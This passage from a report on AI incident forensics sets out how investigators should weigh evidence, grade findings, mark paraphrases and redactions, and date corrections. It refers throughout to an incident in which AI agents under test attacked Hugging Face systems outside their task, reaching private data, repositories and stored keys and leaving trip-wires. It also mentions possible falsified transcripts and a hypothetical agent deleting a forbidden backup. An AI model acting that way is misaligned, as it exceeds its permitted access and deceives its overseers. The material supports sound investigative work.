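Investigators can also overstate a case by counting one piece of evidence twice. In a hypothetical case, an agent deletes a customer's backup. A rules file made the backup off limits, but the transcript is missing the part that would show whether the agent had opened that file. Investigators start with a 50% chance that the agent knew the rule.

Shortly before the deletion, the agent wrote in its chain of thought, "I probably shouldn't touch this folder." Investigators rerun the model and find a remark like this in 30% of runs where it has read the rule and 5% of runs where it has not. The remark is therefore six times as likely if the agent knew. By Bayes' theorem, they multiply the odds they started with by this ratio:

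1 × 6 = 6, so the probability is 6 / (6 + 1) ≈ 86%

A few lines later the agent wrote, "This folder may be off limits." If the investigators treated this as separate evidence of the same strength, they would calculate

1 × 6 × 6 = 36, so the probability would be 36 / (36 + 1) ≈ 97%

This is wrong because the agent read its own first remark before it wrote the second. A cautious agent that had never seen the rule might also repeat its concern. The investigators should compare only runs that already contain the first remark. If 60% of those runs include a second remark whether or not the agent knew the rule, the second remark adds no evidence and the probability stays at 86%. If the share is 75% when the agent knew the rule and 50% when it did not, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises to 90%.

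A record from another source could add more evidence. Suppose a network log shows that the agent downloaded a file of the right size, and this entry is four times as likely if the agent opened the rules as if it didn't. If errors in the log are unrelated to what the agent wrote, the odds that it opened the rules rise to 24 to 1, a probability of 96%.

The double count would matter in court. At 86%, the finding is more likely than not but falls short of the illustrative 95% threshold for a criminal case. The mistaken 97% would seem to meet both standards.

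The starting odds also matter. If the investigators had begun with a 20% chance that the agent knew, the first remark would have raised it only to 60%. They should therefore publish the starting figure and the ratio along with the result. The ratio of six depends on how closely the reruns match the incident, and on whether the model writes down its concerns equally often in both settings.

### A scale for findings

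A report needs a consistent way to tell readers how well the evidence supports each finding. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list standards of evidence and the communication of uncertainty among the unsolved problems of AI forensics, at least for investigators who can see only a system's inputs and outputs. A simple scale could have four grades, from strongest to weakest:

1. **Directly recorded.** A record made at the time shows the event itself, and neither the agent nor anyone with an interest in the outcome is likely to have altered it.
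2. **Corroborated by a separate record.** Someone could have altered the main record, but another record, kept separately, agrees with it.
3. **Inferred.** No reliable record shows the event, but the evidence favours it over the alternatives that the report names.
4. **Not excluded.** The evidence doesn't establish the event, and the investigators could not rule it out.

Dubach uses a similar set of labels for the Hugging Face incident: confirmed, assessed, unknown and corrected. "Corrected" describes the history of a claim rather than its strength, so a report should show it separately. A corrected claim may be well supported or still in doubt.

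The table applies the four grades to claims by Wijk and colleagues. They did not use this scale, so the grades are this report's judgement, based on the evidence they describe.

| Claim | Their wording | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task | Direct quotations from the chain of thought | Directly recorded |
| The agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July | Hugging Face reports it, and "our analysis of transcripts supports" it | Corroborated |
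| Nearly all the attackers ran on two known models | "Our evidence indicates" | Inferred |
| The agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer | The attack "seemed primarily motivated by" this | Inferred |
| Something outside the agents stopped many of them on 12 July | "likely killed by an unexpected external process" | Inferred |
| Other models contributed a small part of the activity | "cannot rule out" | Not excluded |
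| Some transcripts contain more sophisticated falsification | "cannot rule out that we missed instances of this" | Not excluded |

The grade depends on the exact claim. The transcripts record that an agent wrote "outside intended scope". Wijk and colleagues also say that agents "realized" the attack was out of scope and unethical, which is an inference about what the words meant to the model.

The inference about motive is also better supported than the one about the stopped agents. The investigators had transcripts, messages and the agents' trip-wires as evidence of motive, but for the stopped agents they relied mainly on timing and did not examine the ends of the transcripts. Investigators who label a finding "inferred" should therefore also give the main evidence for it and any obvious check they did not make.

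A probability would help too. US intelligence analysts have a fixed vocabulary in which "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. They separately state their confidence in the evidence behind an estimate. The 86% in the backup example would be "very likely", but with low confidence if it came from only a few reruns.

"Not excluded" needs the most care, because it could describe a serious possibility or a remote one. If investigators searched for something and found nothing, they should give the highest rate at which it could still have occurred, given the search.

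Some claims do not belong on the scale because the investigators only passed them on. For example, agents tried to create Hugging Face accounts, and Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI "stated" it had not observed any successes. This wording correctly attributes the claim to OpenAI. A later summary would be wrong to present it as a finding that no agent succeeded.

A report's summary can also make a stronger claim than its body supports. In their summary, Wijk and colleagues write that the agents reached milestones they "could not have achieved working on their own". In the body, they write that even very long-lived agents "likely would not have been able to" reach them, and they add in a footnote that, without more experiments, it is hard to know how difficult some of the milestones were. The stronger wording is right for some of the work, such as a trip-wire that reported to other agents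 after the agent that set it had stopped running. For the rest, the summary should have kept the "likely", because many readers will see only the summary.

Companies' statements have the same problem. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that "all evidence suggests" the models were focused on finding a solution to the test, although it also called its findings preliminary. Its wording was better a week later, when it said that "based on our review to date" it had found nothing else as severe.

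A finding also has to state its limits. Hugging Face reported that five datasets were the only customer content the agents accessed, but that count covers only part of the intrusion. OpenAI said that agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and Dubach notes that they reached an internal database and a stored secret containing 136 keys. Dubach recommends separate sentences for what an intruder accessed, what it changed and what reached the public.

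### Paraphrases and redactions

Readers can judge an inference from an agent's words only if they know which words are the agent's. When Wijk and colleagues could not publish a passage from a chain of thought, they put a paraphrase in curly brackets. Within the paraphrase, they used angle brackets for anything whose meaning they were unsure of. They also said that they had added any bold type in the quotations.

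These marks matter because a paraphrase can remove the detail a finding depends on. "I shouldn't touch this folder" and "I'm not allowed to touch this folder" could both become "the agent recognised a restriction", but the second statement is much better evidence that the agent had read a rule. If a major finding depends on a paraphrase, someone other than the paraphrase's writer should compare it with the original.

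A redaction needs a note where the text is missing, giving the type of information removed and the reason. Wijk and colleagues did this in several places, including where OpenAI had cut details of the main model's training. They also replaced part of one agent's name with "[big]", so readers could still follow that agent through the report.

These notes, and the general assurance on the report's cover, would be more useful if each note also named the findings that depended on the missing material. Similarly, US courts require a party that withholds documents as legally privileged to describe them in enough detail for the other side to challenge the decision. An investigator could list the withheld material in a similar way and let a reviewer compare the list with the unredacted report.

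### Dated corrections

Early accounts of an incident are often incomplete, so their authors should expect to correct them. On 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it was still assessing whether the attack had affected customer data. After publishing its detailed timeline, it made several corrections, which Dubach traced through the page's public edit history:

- **Duration.** The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face's infrastructure.
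- **Datasets.** Hugging Face replaced stronger wording about answer keys with a statement that the names and files of the five datasets "suggest a connection" to the tests.
- **Other organisations.** The people who maintain ExploitGym had no part in OpenAI's test. An unknown third party had set up the software that the agents exploited in the rented sandbox and labelled it CyberGym, after a related test. It included an access point that the original CyberGym doesn't have.

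The correction about duration affects which logs an investigator should request. The correction about other organisations matters for fairness, because readers might otherwise have blamed people whose software was not at fault.

OpenAI instead added dated updates above the original text of its 21 July announcement. The original called the more capable model "pre-release", which could suggest that OpenAI planned to release it. The 28 July update described the model as an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never intended for the public. Readers can see both versions, but someone who quotes only the original paragraph will repeat the misleading description.

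The clearest way to correct a finding is to change the sentence itself and add a dated note there with the old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change. The note should also name any other findings that the correction affects. Wijk and colleagues did part of this in a footnote about the name "PHASEONE", where they explained what they first believed and when they learned it was wrong.

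Correcting one account doesn't automatically correct the others. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July still describes the attacker's model as unknown. In their report of 26 August, Wijk and colleagues described the rented sandbox as running CyberGym, without the qualification Hugging Face had added almost four weeks earlier.
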